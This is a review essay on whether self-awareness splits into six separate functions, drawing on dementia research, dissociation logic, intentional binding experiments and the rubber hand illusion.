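# Self-awareness as a set of separate functions: agency, body ownership, self-recognition, interoception, knowledge boundaries and autobiographical memory

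## What self-awareness is and what the six functions are

Self-awareness is the capacity to take oneself as the object of one's own awareness. Mograbi, Huntley and Critchley (2021) start from this definition in *Self-awareness in Dementia*, but they note that it suggests one continuous self, both observer and observed, while the abilities it covers are varied. People are attending to themselves whether they attend to a racing heart, a gap in their knowledge or a holiday they took ten years ago.

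Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, a review that covers people, animals and machines, list six such abilities: agency, body ownership, self-recognition, interoception, knowledge boundaries and autobiographical memory. Mograbi and colleagues define four of the same six. In place of knowledge boundaries, they list a broader ability to monitor one's own thinking, and they leave out self-recognition and add the regulation of emotion. It matters in practice whether the six are separate abilities or one ability used in six ways. If they are separate, a doctor cannot assume that a patient who has lost much of her autobiographical memory to dementia has also lost the sense of her own body.

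### Self-awareness and phenomenal consciousness

A state is phenomenally conscious if it feels like something to be in it, whether or not one thinks about oneself. A dog that steps on a thorn presumably feels pain, and the pain is enough to make it yelp and lift its paw. To represent itself as the one in pain, the dog would also need some form, however simple, of the thought "this is happening to me". Kandilas, Samolis and colleagues (2026), in *Network Neuroanatomy of Self-Awareness*, accordingly treat self-awareness as narrower than being awake and having experiences. Li and colleagues note that many animals respond to their inner states but may be unable to represent themselves as distinct entities.

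Li and colleagues describe someone who has not eaten for a long time, feels cramps, and then attends to the feeling and comes to know that they are hungry. They count the cramps alone as a perceptual kind of self-awareness, but on the definition above only the knowledge clearly qualifies, since a cramp can hurt without any thought of who has it. Self-knowledge may also occur without feeling. A program can keep an accurate record of its own errors and battery level, and as Li and colleagues point out, having a computational model of oneself is not the same as having subjective experience.

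### The six functions in one scene

The six functions usually operate together without anyone noticing them. For example, a hungry woman walks into her kitchen and reaches for a cup. She sees her reflection in the oven door. She hears an actor on the radio and can't remember his name, though she is sure she knows it. Her hunger reminds her of the toast she ate for breakfast yesterday.

The sense of agency is the sense of causing and controlling one's own actions. When she reaches for the cup, it makes the reach feel like something she is doing, rather than something happening to her arm. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes people as normally only minimally aware of this sense while they act. She would notice its absence much more easily, because she would feel that someone else was moving her arm towards the cup.

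Body ownership is the sense that a body or body part is one's own. It is easy to confuse with agency because a normal reach involves both. If a friend takes her wrist and lifts it towards the cup, she has ownership without agency, since she did not make the movement but still feels that the arm is hers. Without ownership, she would look at the arm lying on the table and insist that it belonged to another person, a delusion neurologists call somatoparaphrenia.

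Self-recognition means identifying an image, voice or product as oneself or one's own. Examples are recognising one's face in the oven door and one's handwriting on the shopping list. A woman who lacked it might see her reflection clearly and describe it as a woman of about fifty, but think it was someone else.

She feels hunger through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, which also covers heartbeat and breath. Without it, she would still grow shaky and short-tempered when her body ran short of fuel, but she wouldn't feel hungry and would have to eat by the clock.

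Trying to recall the actor's name involves knowledge boundaries, the function of telling what one knows from what one does not. Failing to produce the name is an ordinary lapse of memory, but she uses this function when she recognizes that she has failed and feels confident that the name will come. Without it, she might give a wrong name with complete confidence, or give up on one she knew. Mograbi and colleagues treat underestimating one's own performance as poor insight just as much as overestimating it. Judging what one knows is part of metacognition, which is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking.

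Autobiographical memory is memory of one's own life. Part of it is episodic memory, which holds particular events that one can relive, such as eating the toast. The rest is personal semantic memory, which holds facts she knows about herself without reliving anything, such as where she was born or that she is impatient. If she lost her episodic memory, she might still know that she usually has toast but be unable to recall any particular morning when she ate it.

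### Automatic signals and reportable judgements

Most of the functions have an implicit level, at which an automatic signal guides behaviour, and an explicit level, at which the person forms a judgement and can report it. Agency is the clearest example. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, distinguish the feeling of agency, an automatic registration of whether one is the source of a movement, from the judgement of agency, a belief about who made it. The judgement rests largely on the feeling but also draws on background knowledge. A woman who hears a cup fall behind her and knows she is alone in the room will conclude that she knocked it over, with or without a feeling of agency. The automatic registration can't require a sophisticated mind, because Synofzik and colleagues cite evidence that crickets, which probably have no concepts, can tell sensory events they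 produce themselves from events with an outside cause.

Mograbi and colleagues find similar pairs of implicit and explicit processes in other functions. When a person makes a mistake in a task, the brain produces an early electrical response and then a later one, and awareness of the mistake is associated with the later one. Reflexes regulate the body's state without awareness, though a person can feel some of the same changes. Habits of movement retain something from a person's past that the person need not consciously recall. Strictly, only the explicit level fits the definition of self-awareness, because a signal that never reaches awareness does not make a person the object of their own awareness. Mograbi and colleagues count both levels. Whether to include the implicit level matters most for animals and machines, where it is often the only level that tests can measure.

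There is little evidence that the levels are separate. The 2018 review *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* cited only one experiment that had shown this. In that experiment, reported in *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012) had 20 people press a key whenever they felt the urge. Half of the presses, at random, produced a tone a quarter of a second later. The implicit measure was intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary act and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Participants read the time of each press off a fast-moving clock hand. The further their reports shifted towards the tone, compared with a session that had no tones, the stronger the binding. For the explicit measure, they rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed the next press would produce a tone.

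Binding grew stronger after longer runs of presses with tones. Moore and colleagues expected the ratings to fall steadily instead, as in the gambler's fallacy, where a run of one outcome makes people think the other is due. The steady fall did not appear (p = 0.64). A single tone raised expectation, and longer runs tended to lower it. Moore and colleagues concluded that the two levels are separable but probably not fully independent. The study gives this conclusion weak support, because it had only 20 participants and predicting a tone is different from judging who caused it. Synofzik and colleagues also question whether binding measures agency specifically, since it may track causation in general.

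### What it means to call two functions separate

Two functions are separate if one can fail or change without the other. This is the sense of "separate" that evidence can bear on. Separate functions can still have something in common, just as a kettle and a toaster can each break alone but both stop when the fuse blows.

Researchers call it a dissociation when damage or an experiment changes one function and leaves another unchanged. Suppose two patients take a test of agency and a test of episodic memory, each scored out of 100, and healthy people score 85 or more on both.

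| | Agency test | Memory test |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 90 | 50 |
| Patient B | 55 | 88 |

Patient A's normal agency and poor memory don't, on their own, show that her injury damaged a memory system and spared a separate agency system. The memory test may just be harder. If both tests draw on one resource, such as attention, and the injury has halved it, she could still score 90 on the easier test while dropping to 50 on the harder one. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, repeats an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, that a patient who can read common words but not rare ones is no reason to believe in two reading systems.

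One function may also need everything the other needs and something more. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that new memories reached long-term storage by way of short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this view well. After brain surgery he could repeat six digits but could not form memories of new events, so the surgery seemed to have removed something extra that long-term memory requires. Then Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, KF, who had the reverse pattern. According to Davies, Shallice's first response was that this was "theoretically impossible", but the balance of opinion moved towards a second route into long-term memory.

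Patient B shows the reverse pattern, as KF did for theories of memory, so the two patients form a double dissociation. Suppose one resource lies behind both tests, and having more of it never makes anyone worse at either. A beats B on agency, so A must have more of the resource left, but B beats A on memory, so B must have more. Both cannot be true, so the one-resource explanation fails. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a formal proof along these lines. The argument requires knowing which end of each scale counts as more of the ability. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* points out that reversing one scale turns the dissociation into an association.

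The important comparison is between the patients on each test, down the columns. If B instead scored 10 on agency and 25 on memory, each patient would still do better on a different test, which looks like a double dissociation, but A would beat B on both. A single resource can explain all four scores if agency holds up under moderate damage to that resource and then collapses, while memory declines in proportion to the damage. Davies also credits this point to Shallice.

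Even the original table is compatible with a great deal of shared machinery. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines someone who knows no anatomy and tries to work out digestion from allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts, so the investigator infers two digestive systems. There is only one, with small chemical differences late in the process. Back-up strategies can also make a shared system look like separate ones. Healthy people use their legs and right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. A person with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but cannot write on the blackboard, while a person with injured legs can still write sitting down but cannot pick fruit.

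Chater concludes that double dissociation is unreliable as a general principle for finding the parts of the mind. Davies replies, in effect, that scientists should use it like other evidence, to favour the best available explanation, and that it was never a proof. The two positions are compatible. A proper double dissociation rules out the simplest account, in which both functions depend on one resource, but further work is needed to establish how much they share. Finding that two functions fail together is weaker evidence still, because one stroke can damage two neighbouring regions that do different jobs.

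Test scores are also noisy. A patient with equal damage to two abilities will often score slightly better on one test than the other, and if the cut-off for "normal" falls between the two scores, the result looks like a dissociation. Davies therefore endorses a stricter rule from John Crawford and colleagues, which requires the patient's two scores to differ significantly from each other. What counts as a deficit also depends on how much healthy people's scores vary. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule* describes 64 patients with damage to a part of the brain that handles visual recognition. The healthy comparison group read single words so consistently that a slight slowing could count as a deficit, but their scores for recognising faces and objects varied much more.

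Clean selective deficits were rare in the series, as that title indicates. Journals can give the opposite impression, because a patient with a striking selective deficit makes a better case report than one with a mixture of deficits. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, argue that the choice of patients limits the theoretical claims a study can support. One well-tested patient can show that a split is possible, but a researcher who searches hundreds of patients for splits will find some by chance.

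### What a weak correlation can show

Test scores from healthy people provide another kind of evidence. If two functions depend on the same mechanisms, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other. A near-zero correlation between two good tests in a large sample counts against a strong common ability. The functions could still share some parts, because a part that works about equally well in everyone would not make the scores correlate.

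Much depends on the tests being good. A test's reliability is the degree to which people keep their relative positions when they take it again, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. Random error in one test has no connection with random error in the other, so it drags the correlation between them towards zero. The highest correlation that one can expect to observe is the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

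maximum correlation = √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

*Reliability of individual differences in distractor suppression driven by statistical learning* gives an example from attention research. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.68, the expected correlation between them is at most 0.42, even if the underlying abilities correlate perfectly. If the abilities correlate at 0.5, the expected correlation drops to about 0.21, which a study of 40 people would usually fail to distinguish from zero.

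Low reliability is common in some of the tasks that experimenters trust most, as Hedge and colleagues describe in *The reliability paradox*. In the Stroop task, the example used in *Reliability and statistical power*, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. They are slower to name blue ink when the word is "red", and the effect shows up even in small samples. Yet the size of a person's effect on one occasion is often a poor guide to its size on the next. When an effect is much the same in everyone, it is hard to use it to distinguish one person from another. According to *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, unreliable tests also shrink measured differences between groups, such as patients and healthy people.

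Agency research has run into this difficulty. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, compared tones that people triggered themselves with tones triggered by a computer. They reproduced two standard implicit effects, temporal binding and a weaker perception of self-triggered tones. Across individuals, neither effect correlated significantly with the other or with explicit reports of agency. The lack of correlation with explicit reports is hard to attribute to separate implicit and explicit levels of agency, because the two implicit measures should then have correlated with each other.

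Later results are mixed. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no significant link between binding and questionnaire scores, in patients or in the comparison group. In virtual reality, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* found that people with stronger binding gave higher agency ratings in only one of six conditions, active movement with the shortest delay. The review *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism Linking Aging and the Sense of Agency* suggests that weak correlations may reflect two real levels of agency and need not mean that either measure is invalid. That may well be true, but supporting it requires giving each test to the same people twice and checking that their scores are stable.

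## How psychologists have divided the self

Researchers have to define two functions before they can test whether one can fail without the other. This report's list of six functions is recent. Psychologists and philosophers have divided the self in many other ways since the nineteenth century, and their criteria for dividing it determine which parts should be able to fail separately.

### From James to Morin

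In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James separated the self as knower, the "I", from the self as known, the "Me". If someone thinks "I am impatient", the impatience belongs to the Me, and the I is whatever is doing the thinking. James split the Me further into a material self (the body, but also clothes, family and home), a social self (recognition from other people) and a spiritual self (mental faculties and dispositions). He described people whose Me had changed through lost memories, false memories or alternating personalities. The I is much harder to test, because a person would need a working I to report that it had failed. All six functions in this report concern what people can know about themselves, so they are divisions of the Me.

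In *Five Kinds of Self-Knowledge* (1988), Ulric Neisser divided the self into five kinds according to the information each is based on. The ecological self is based on perceiving one's surroundings. A person looking at a cup, for example, also sees where she is standing and which way she is moving. The interpersonal self is based on exchanged looks, gestures and tones of voice, and the extended self on memory and anticipation. The private self appears when a child discovers that other people do not share her experiences. The conceptual self consists of beliefs about oneself, many of them learned from one's culture. Neisser argued that the five develop differently in childhood and can be affected by different disorders. If so, a person who lost her memory should still perceive where she is standing.

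In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed three levels of self, each built on the one below. The proto-self is the brain's running map of the state of the body, of which the person is unaware. The core self is a brief sense that something is happening to oneself, and it starts afresh with each new object of attention. The autobiographical self adds memories and plans. On this account, brain damage can take away the autobiographical self and leave the core self, but losing the core self should always mean losing the autobiographical self too. Damasio pointed to certain epileptic seizures in which people go on moving about but show no sign of either.

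The philosopher Shaun Gallagher, in *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), divides the self into two parts by how far each extends in time. The minimal self is the awareness of being the subject of a present experience. The narrative self has a past and a future, and exists in the stories that people tell about themselves and that others tell about them. An amnesic patient should lose much of the narrative self but keep the minimal self.

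Gallagher also splits the minimal self into agency and ownership, drawing on a puzzle about the word "I". Someone who says "I think it is raining" may be wrong about the rain but apparently cannot be wrong about who is thinking. But someone who has lost all feeling of where her arm is, and who watches a film of another person's arm, may say "I am moving my arm to the left" and be mistaken about whose arm it is. Some people with schizophrenia seem to make this kind of mistake even about thinking. One patient reported thoughts that entered her mind but belonged to "this chap, Chris". Philosophers dispute whether this is a real exception. Gallagher thinks she still has a sense of ownership, since she knows that the thoughts occur in her own mind, but has lost the sense of agency, the sense that she is producing them. Her narrative self evidently still works, because she can explain the thoughts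 by attributing them to Chris.

Reports of "losing the self" under psychedelic drugs or in meditation give some support to dividing the self into bodily and narrative parts. Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness*, argue that the phrase covers several experiences. Some involve memory and thoughts about oneself, while others involve the sense of having a body with boundaries. This is a proposal, and much of the evidence is people's own descriptions of unusual states.

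Alain Morin (2006) compared nine models of consciousness and found many different names for similar levels. His own scheme runs from unconsciousness through consciousness and self-awareness to meta-self-awareness, which is awareness that one is self-aware. Li and colleagues take from Morin the distinction illustrated earlier by hunger cramps and the knowledge that one is hungry. A scheme of levels predicts that a person can lose the upper levels and keep the lower ones, as presumably happens when someone is falling asleep. It doesn't predict whether agency can fail while memory stays intact, because a person can attend to either one at the same level.

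### The 2021 taxonomy

Mograbi and colleagues drew up their taxonomy to describe what dementia damages and what it spares. It has six entries.

| Process | Definition | Associated brain regions |
|---|---|---|
| Interoception | Sense of the physiological condition of the whole body | Insula; brainstem and other subcortical regions that keep the body's state stable |
| Proprioception and body ownership | Mapping the relative position of body parts; the feeling of owning a body | Somatosensory cortex, thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum, motor areas |
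| Agency | Sense of generating one's own actions | Angular gyrus and other temporoparietal regions, motor areas |
| Metacognition | Monitoring, knowledge and regulation of cognition | Anterior cingulate and frontal cortex |
| Emotional regulation | Monitoring and regulation of emotion | Loops linking cortical and subcortical regions |
| Autobiographical memory | Records of information about oneself, both specific episodes and general knowledge | Medial and lateral temporal regions, medial prefrontal cortex |

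A process does not necessarily require the regions listed for it in the last column. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* describes a man with damage to the insula, anterior cingulate, medial prefrontal cortex and medial temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. Going by the table, he should have had trouble with at least interoception, metacognition and memory. He had severe amnesia, but he recognised himself, had a normal sense of agency and a stable idea of who he was, and could still judge his own thinking.

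Mograbi, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Networks, Neurotransmitters and Psychedelics*, sort the six processes into two groups. They put interoception, body ownership and agency under bodily self-awareness, and metacognition, emotional regulation and autobiographical memory under self-representations. They favour these six because the processes occur at every level of complexity, from basic sensation to reflection, some appear in other species, and they correspond to things any organism must do to survive, such as monitoring itself, keeping a boundary with the outside and storing information. They call the taxonomy "non-exhaustive".

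If the two groups are natural units, the processes in each should tend to change together. The drug studies in the same review give mixed evidence for this. Classic psychedelics, such as LSD and psilocybin, affect emotional regulation and autobiographical memory more consistently than they affect the bodily processes, which fits the grouping. Nobody has directly tested their effects on metacognition. Ketamine, an anaesthetic, affects processes in both groups. It makes people more prone to feel that a fake hand is their own, changes the perceived timing of their actions and effects, and worsens their judgements of their own performance. Both patterns are uncertain because few of the studies used a task designed for the process in question. The man with the damaged insula is a clearer problem for the grouping, since he had severe amnesia but kept his metacognition, and autobiographical memory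 and metacognition both belong to self-representations.

### Where the list of six came from

Li and colleagues give their list of six in one sentence and cite two works for it. One is Chapman, Colvin and Cosentino (2020), in *Translational aspects of the multidisciplinary study of metacognition*. The other is *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Self-Awareness*, a review by Mograbi, Hall, Arantes and Huntley that appeared online in 2023 and in print in 2024. According to Mograbi and colleagues in the psychedelics paper, that review continues the 2021 taxonomy and explains how the brain's predictions about incoming signals might combine the processes into a single sense of self. The list of six therefore comes from the 2021 table, with the three differences noted earlier.

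*AI Awareness*, by Li and colleagues, divides awareness into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Metacognition has its own category, which is probably why self-awareness includes only one part of it, knowing the limits of one's knowledge.

Adding self-recognition was a smaller change than it looks, because Mograbi and colleagues had already included mirror self-recognition under body ownership when they turned to patients in 2021. Li and colleagues made it a separate function. Their review covered animals and machines as well as people, and researchers had already tested whether apes recognize themselves in mirrors and whether language models recognize their own text.

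Leaving out emotional regulation is harder to justify. *Specifying the self* (2012) argues that the processes that match movement to sensation, keep the body's state stable and regulate emotion all create a functional distinction between self and non-self. On that view, there is as much reason to include emotional regulation as agency. Much of emotional regulation falls outside the strict definition of self-awareness, because people often calm themselves down without noticing, but the automatic side of agency falls outside it too.

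Other lists from the same period divide the self differently. *The Seven Selves of Dementia* (2021), which Mograbi co-wrote, appeared six months before the table above. It lists an embodied, an agentic, an implicit and a critical self, a surrogate self built from other people's views, an extended self that includes possessions, and an emergent self. The first six were chosen from aspects that researchers had already studied in dementia, and the emergent self was added to cover how they interact. In September 2026 Kandilas and colleagues divided the field into self-referential processing, metacognition and embodiment.

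The table below matches the main schemes to the six functions. The earlier authors did not have these six in mind, so some placements are debatable.

| Author | Where the six functions fall | Parts that match none of the six | Functions without a clear place |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | Material self: body ownership, interoception, self-recognition. Spiritual self: agency, knowledge boundaries. The Me over time: autobiographical memory | The I; social self | None |
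| Neisser | Ecological self: agency, body ownership. Private self: interoception, knowledge boundaries. Conceptual self: self-recognition, personal semantic memory. Extended self: episodic memory | Interpersonal self | None |
| Damasio | Proto-self: the unfelt side of interoception. Core self: felt interoception, agency, body ownership. Autobiographical self: autobiographical memory, self-recognition | None | Knowledge boundaries |
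| Gallagher | Minimal self: agency, body ownership. Narrative self: autobiographical memory | None | Self-recognition, interoception, knowledge boundaries |
| Morin | Self-awareness: all six | Unconsciousness; consciousness; meta-self-awareness | None |
| Mograbi and colleagues | One entry each for interoception, agency and autobiographical memory. Body ownership also covers self-recognition. Metacognition covers knowledge boundaries | Emotional regulation | None |

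Authors largely choose which parts of the self to list, depending on how they define self-awareness and what the list is for. A doctor treating dementia has good reason to include emotional regulation, because patients become agitated and angry. James and Neisser included a social part. This report's list of six has none, though nobody has shown that people lack one.

How a list divides the self into functions is a claim about people, and it can be wrong. For example, listing self-recognition under body ownership implies that the two belong together. A patient who feels that her body is hers but mistakes her reflection for a stranger would be evidence for listing them separately.

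Bodily awareness and memory appear in almost every scheme, which suggests that these categories are real and not simply invented. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the schemes had been developed independently, but Mograbi and colleagues build on Damasio, and Li and colleagues build on Mograbi.

### List, hierarchy or cluster

Even a correct list of these functions would not show how they relate. The simplest possibility is that they are independent, so any one can fail while the others still work. Double dissociations between every pair would support this. Evidence against it would be a pair in which losing one function always meant losing the other, provided the cause was not just damage to neighbouring brain regions. Some dependence seems unavoidable, because the woman in the kitchen could not recognise her reflection without stored knowledge of what she looks like, which is arguably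 a piece of personal semantic memory.

In a hierarchical model of the self, higher functions depend on lower ones. Mograbi and colleagues follow Damasio in placing interoception at the core, with more elaborate forms of self-awareness built on top. They predict that dementia will damage the higher functions more than the lower ones. A person who kept a higher function but lacked a lower one would be evidence against this model. Their own review includes a possible example in Alzheimer's disease, where interoception appears impaired while body ownership and agency persist, although the evidence on all three is thin.

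A defender of the hierarchy could reply that the tests measure how well patients detect their heartbeats, while the higher functions depend on the unconscious regulation of the body, which still works. This may be right, but then no patient could provide evidence against the theory, because a person whose body had stopped regulating itself altogether would die before their memory could be tested. To make the hierarchy testable, its defenders need to say in advance which measurable part of interoception the higher functions require.

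Higher self-functions may also depend on lower ones only during development. *The Seven Selves of Dementia* describes the earlier self-processes as scaffolding for the later ones, which could mean that the later ones persist if the earlier ones are lost. An adult who lost interoception and kept everything else would therefore not refute this view. Refuting it would require someone who had lacked the lower function since birth and developed the higher one anyway.

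Gallagher proposed a third structure in *A Pattern Theory of Self* (2013). He treats a self as a cluster of features that influence one another, including bodily, emotional, social, cognitive and narrative ones. A self needs enough of them in a suitable pattern, but no single feature is necessary. If self-awareness works like this, losing one function should change it without ending it, and the functions should affect each other in both directions. Finding a function whose loss always ended self-awareness, or functions that never affected each other, would count against the theory. Its weakness is that almost any patient can be made to fit it unless someone specifies how many features a self needs or which combinations are enough.

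Mograbi and colleagues combine the last two structures. Besides the hierarchy, they suggest that a unified sense of self emerges from many sources, some of which can compensate when others fail. This would explain why people with severe dementia still seem to have a unified sense of self. But if something else can replace a lower function, a higher function does not strictly need it, so the two ideas conflict unless compensation happens only above the base of the hierarchy. Memory might then make up for poor metacognition, but nothing could make up for lost interoception, and people who lose interoception should suffer a wider loss of self-awareness than people who lose their memories.

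## Experiments on agency and body ownership

Most of the schemes above put agency and body ownership side by side, and in daily life the two nearly always occur together. If any two of the six functions are a single ability, this pair is a good candidate. They are also among the easiest to test, because an experimenter can produce or remove either one in a healthy person within minutes.

### Two accounts of agency

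The best-known theory of agency, the comparator model, grew out of research on how the brain controls movement. Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants her cup. She intends to reach for it, and her brain turns that intention into a motor command to her arm muscles. It also makes a copy of the command, called an efference copy, and uses it to predict what she is about to see and feel, such as her hand moving to the right and her elbow straightening. Her brain then compares this prediction with the actual feedback. If they match, she feels that she made the movement. If a friend pulls her arm towards the cup instead, her brain has sent no command, so it has no prediction to compare with the feedback.

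Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012), in *Moving a rubber hand that feels like your own*, credit Chris Frith and colleagues with proposing in 2000 that this comparison produces the sense of agency. The proposal is appealing partly because the brain needs such predictions anyway to control movements quickly, so producing the sense of agency would take little extra processing. Faults in the comparison might also explain delusions of control, in which people feel that somebody else is moving their limbs.

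Ordinary mistakes seem to be a problem for the model. A man who throws a ball of paper at a bin and misses sees a result he didn't intend, but he doesn't conclude that someone else threw the paper. A defender of the model can answer that the comparison covers the movement of his arm, which felt as predicted, and not the flight of the paper. That answer doesn't explain the earlier case of the cup that fell behind the woman, because her brain had made no prediction about the cup.

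Synofzik and colleagues treat the comparison as one cue among several, including the sight of the limb, the presence of other people, and the person's existing beliefs about her situation. The brain weights each cue by how reliable it is at the time. In the usual mathematical version, the weight is proportional to one divided by the cue's variance. For example, a woman moves a computer mouse. Her internal signals indicate a movement 10 degrees left of straight ahead, but the cursor on the screen goes 20 degrees left. If the internal signals have a typical error of 10 degrees and her sight has a typical error of 5 degrees, the variances are 100 and 25, so sight gets four times the weight. The combined estimate is 18 degrees, which is close to what she saw, so she will probably accept the cursor's path as her own doing.

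Prior thoughts can also act as a cue. In *Apparent mental causation* (1999), Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had a participant and an accomplice share control of a cursor that moved over pictures of small objects. Sometimes the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. Participants rated the stop as more intended if they had heard the word "swan" through headphones a few seconds earlier than if they had heard it half a minute earlier or just afterwards. Hearing the word didn't add a motor command, so the comparison alone can't explain the difference. But the study relied on ratings, so a supporter of the comparator model can say that the word changed people's judgement of agency without changing the underlying feeling.

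### Intentional binding

Asking people whether they caused an event invites them to reason about it. Intentional binding, the implicit measure introduced earlier, seemed to avoid this because participants report only when events happened. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) had nine people time events on a clock like the one Moore and colleagues used, with a hand that went round every 2.56 seconds. In some blocks of trials, only one event occurred: the participant pressed a key when she chose, a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex made her hand twitch, the magnetic stimulator clicked over a part of the brain where it caused no movement, or a tone sounded. She then reported when the event had happened. In other blocks, the tone followed the press, twitch or click after 250 milliseconds (ms), and she reported the time of one of the two events. The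 difference between her reports for an event alone and in a pair shows how far the pairing shifted its perceived time.

| First event | Shift in its judged time | Shift in the tone's judged time | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

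Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific process for binding intentional actions to their effects. The twitch is a questionable comparison, however, because a magnetic pulse that jerks one's hand is startling. They suggest that surprise might have made the twitch and the tone seem further apart in time than they were. Later experiments in which a machine presses the person's finger down have generally found weaker binding than for intentional actions, but without this increase in perceived separation.

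Their second experiment raises another doubt. Twelve students pressed a key and judged when a tone came. When the tone always followed after 250 ms, their judgements were 97 ms earlier than for a tone played alone. The shift fell to 35 ms with a delay of 450 ms, and to 11 ms with one of 650 ms. Mixing the delays at random cut the shift at 250 ms to 32 ms and eliminated it at the longer delays. Binding therefore depends on the effect coming soon and predictably. Both features are signs of any cause and effect, so a general process for detecting causes could produce the same results.

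Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility in virtual reality in *Intentional binding without intentional action*. According to *Intentional binding* by Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), who later repeated the experiment, participants pressed a virtual button themselves, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it go down on its own, and then estimated the time until a tone. The judged interval shrank as much when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button, and it shrank less when the button moved on its own. In a follow-up, participants reported more agency when they pressed the button than when they watched, so agency differed between these two conditions although binding did not.

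Suzuki and colleagues call the effect causal binding. They propose that the brain perceives events as closer together in space and time when it infers that they have a common cause, as one of the team explains in NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019). On this view, pressing a button oneself is just one good reason to infer that the press caused the tone.

Wiesing and Zimmermann got a different result. Their 26 participants judged the interval to be 271 ms on average when they pressed the button, 308 ms when the button moved by itself and 335 ms when they watched a hand press it. They suspected that such a difference had been hidden in the original study because it mixed short and long intervals, which draws estimates towards the middle, so they presented each interval in a separate run. But binding was also stronger for active presses in a second experiment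 that went back to the random order, so the mixing can't fully explain the disagreement. A direct replication did not reproduce the original findings either.

Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intentions cause binding and causality does not, but their data don't fully support this. The true intervals averaged 467 ms, so people underestimated them in all three conditions, including the two without any action. Someone who presses a button can also better predict when it will go down than someone who watches, and Haggard's second experiment showed that predictability affects binding. Acting probably adds to binding, but binding alone can't show that a person feels agency. Researchers would have to show that it exceeds the binding produced by watching the same events.

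### The rubber hand illusion

Body ownership is hard to study because a participant's own hand is always present. Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen got around this in *Rubber hands 'feel' touch that eyes see* (1998). Each of their ten participants rested an arm behind a screen and looked at a life-sized rubber hand on the table. The experimenters stroked the hidden hand and the rubber hand with two paintbrushes, matching the timing as closely as they could. Participants commonly reported that they felt the touch where they saw the brush, and that the rubber hand seemed to be their own.

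The rubber hand illusion usually begins after 10 to 12 seconds of stroking, and a delay of more than 300 ms between the seen and felt strokes breaks it, according to *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement* (Berger, Coppi and Ehrsson, 2023). *Body ownership and the four-hand illusion* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) lists other conditions that earlier researchers found to prevent it, including an object that doesn't look like a hand, a fake hand that is too far away or points the wrong way, and brushes that move in different directions on the two hands.

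Chen and colleagues think these limits are less strict than they seem. Their participants wore a headset that showed the experimenter's hands where the participants' own should be, and the participants' hands as if from across the table. When all four hands tapped and were touched in synchrony, 17 of 25 people agreed that they seemed to have two extra hands. This is a weak exception to the posture rule, because the hands that pointed the wrong way were the participants' own.

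Researchers usually measure the illusion by asking participants to rate statements such as "I felt as if the rubber hand was my hand" from −3 to +3. They include control statements that sound similar but don't describe the illusion, such as one about having more than one right hand, to catch people who agree with everything. Some also threaten the rubber hand with a knife and measure how much the participant sweats. The most common behavioural measure is proprioceptive drift. Participants close their eyes and point to where they feel their hidden hand is, and after the illusion they tend to point closer to the rubber hand than they did before.

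Drift is a useful check on the ratings, but it doesn't measure ownership directly. In *No causal link between changes in hand position sense and feeling* (Abdulkarim and Ehrsson, 2015), the experimenters mechanically moved the participant's hidden hand to see whether changing its position would change the feeling of ownership. They found no causal link.

### Sight and touch with one cause or two

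Marie Chancel, Henrik Ehrsson and Wei Ji Ma (2022), in *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, explain the timing limit as an inference about causes. If the stroke a person sees is the same event as the stroke she feels, the two should coincide. If they are separate events, they could be any distance apart in time. Her brain has only a noisy measurement of the delay, and from it must work out which is more likely. In a simple form, the calculation is:

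odds of one cause = [p / (1 − p)] × [N(x; 0, σ²) / N(x; 0, σ² + s²)]

Here x is the measured delay, and p is the probability, before any stroke arrives, that there is a single cause. σ is the typical error in measuring a delay, and s is the typical size of the delays that separate causes would produce. N(x; 0, v) is the height at x of a bell curve centred on zero with variance v. If the odds are above 1, the rubber hand feels like the person's own.

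Suppose p is 0.5 and s is 300 ms. The table gives the probability of a single cause for someone who sees the rubber hand clearly and for someone who sees it blurred and so measures delays less precisely.

| Measured delay | Clear view (σ = 100 ms) | Blurred view (σ = 200 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 76% | 64% |
| 100 ms | 67% | 62% |
| 200 ms | 34% | 56% |
| 300 ms | 5% | 45% |

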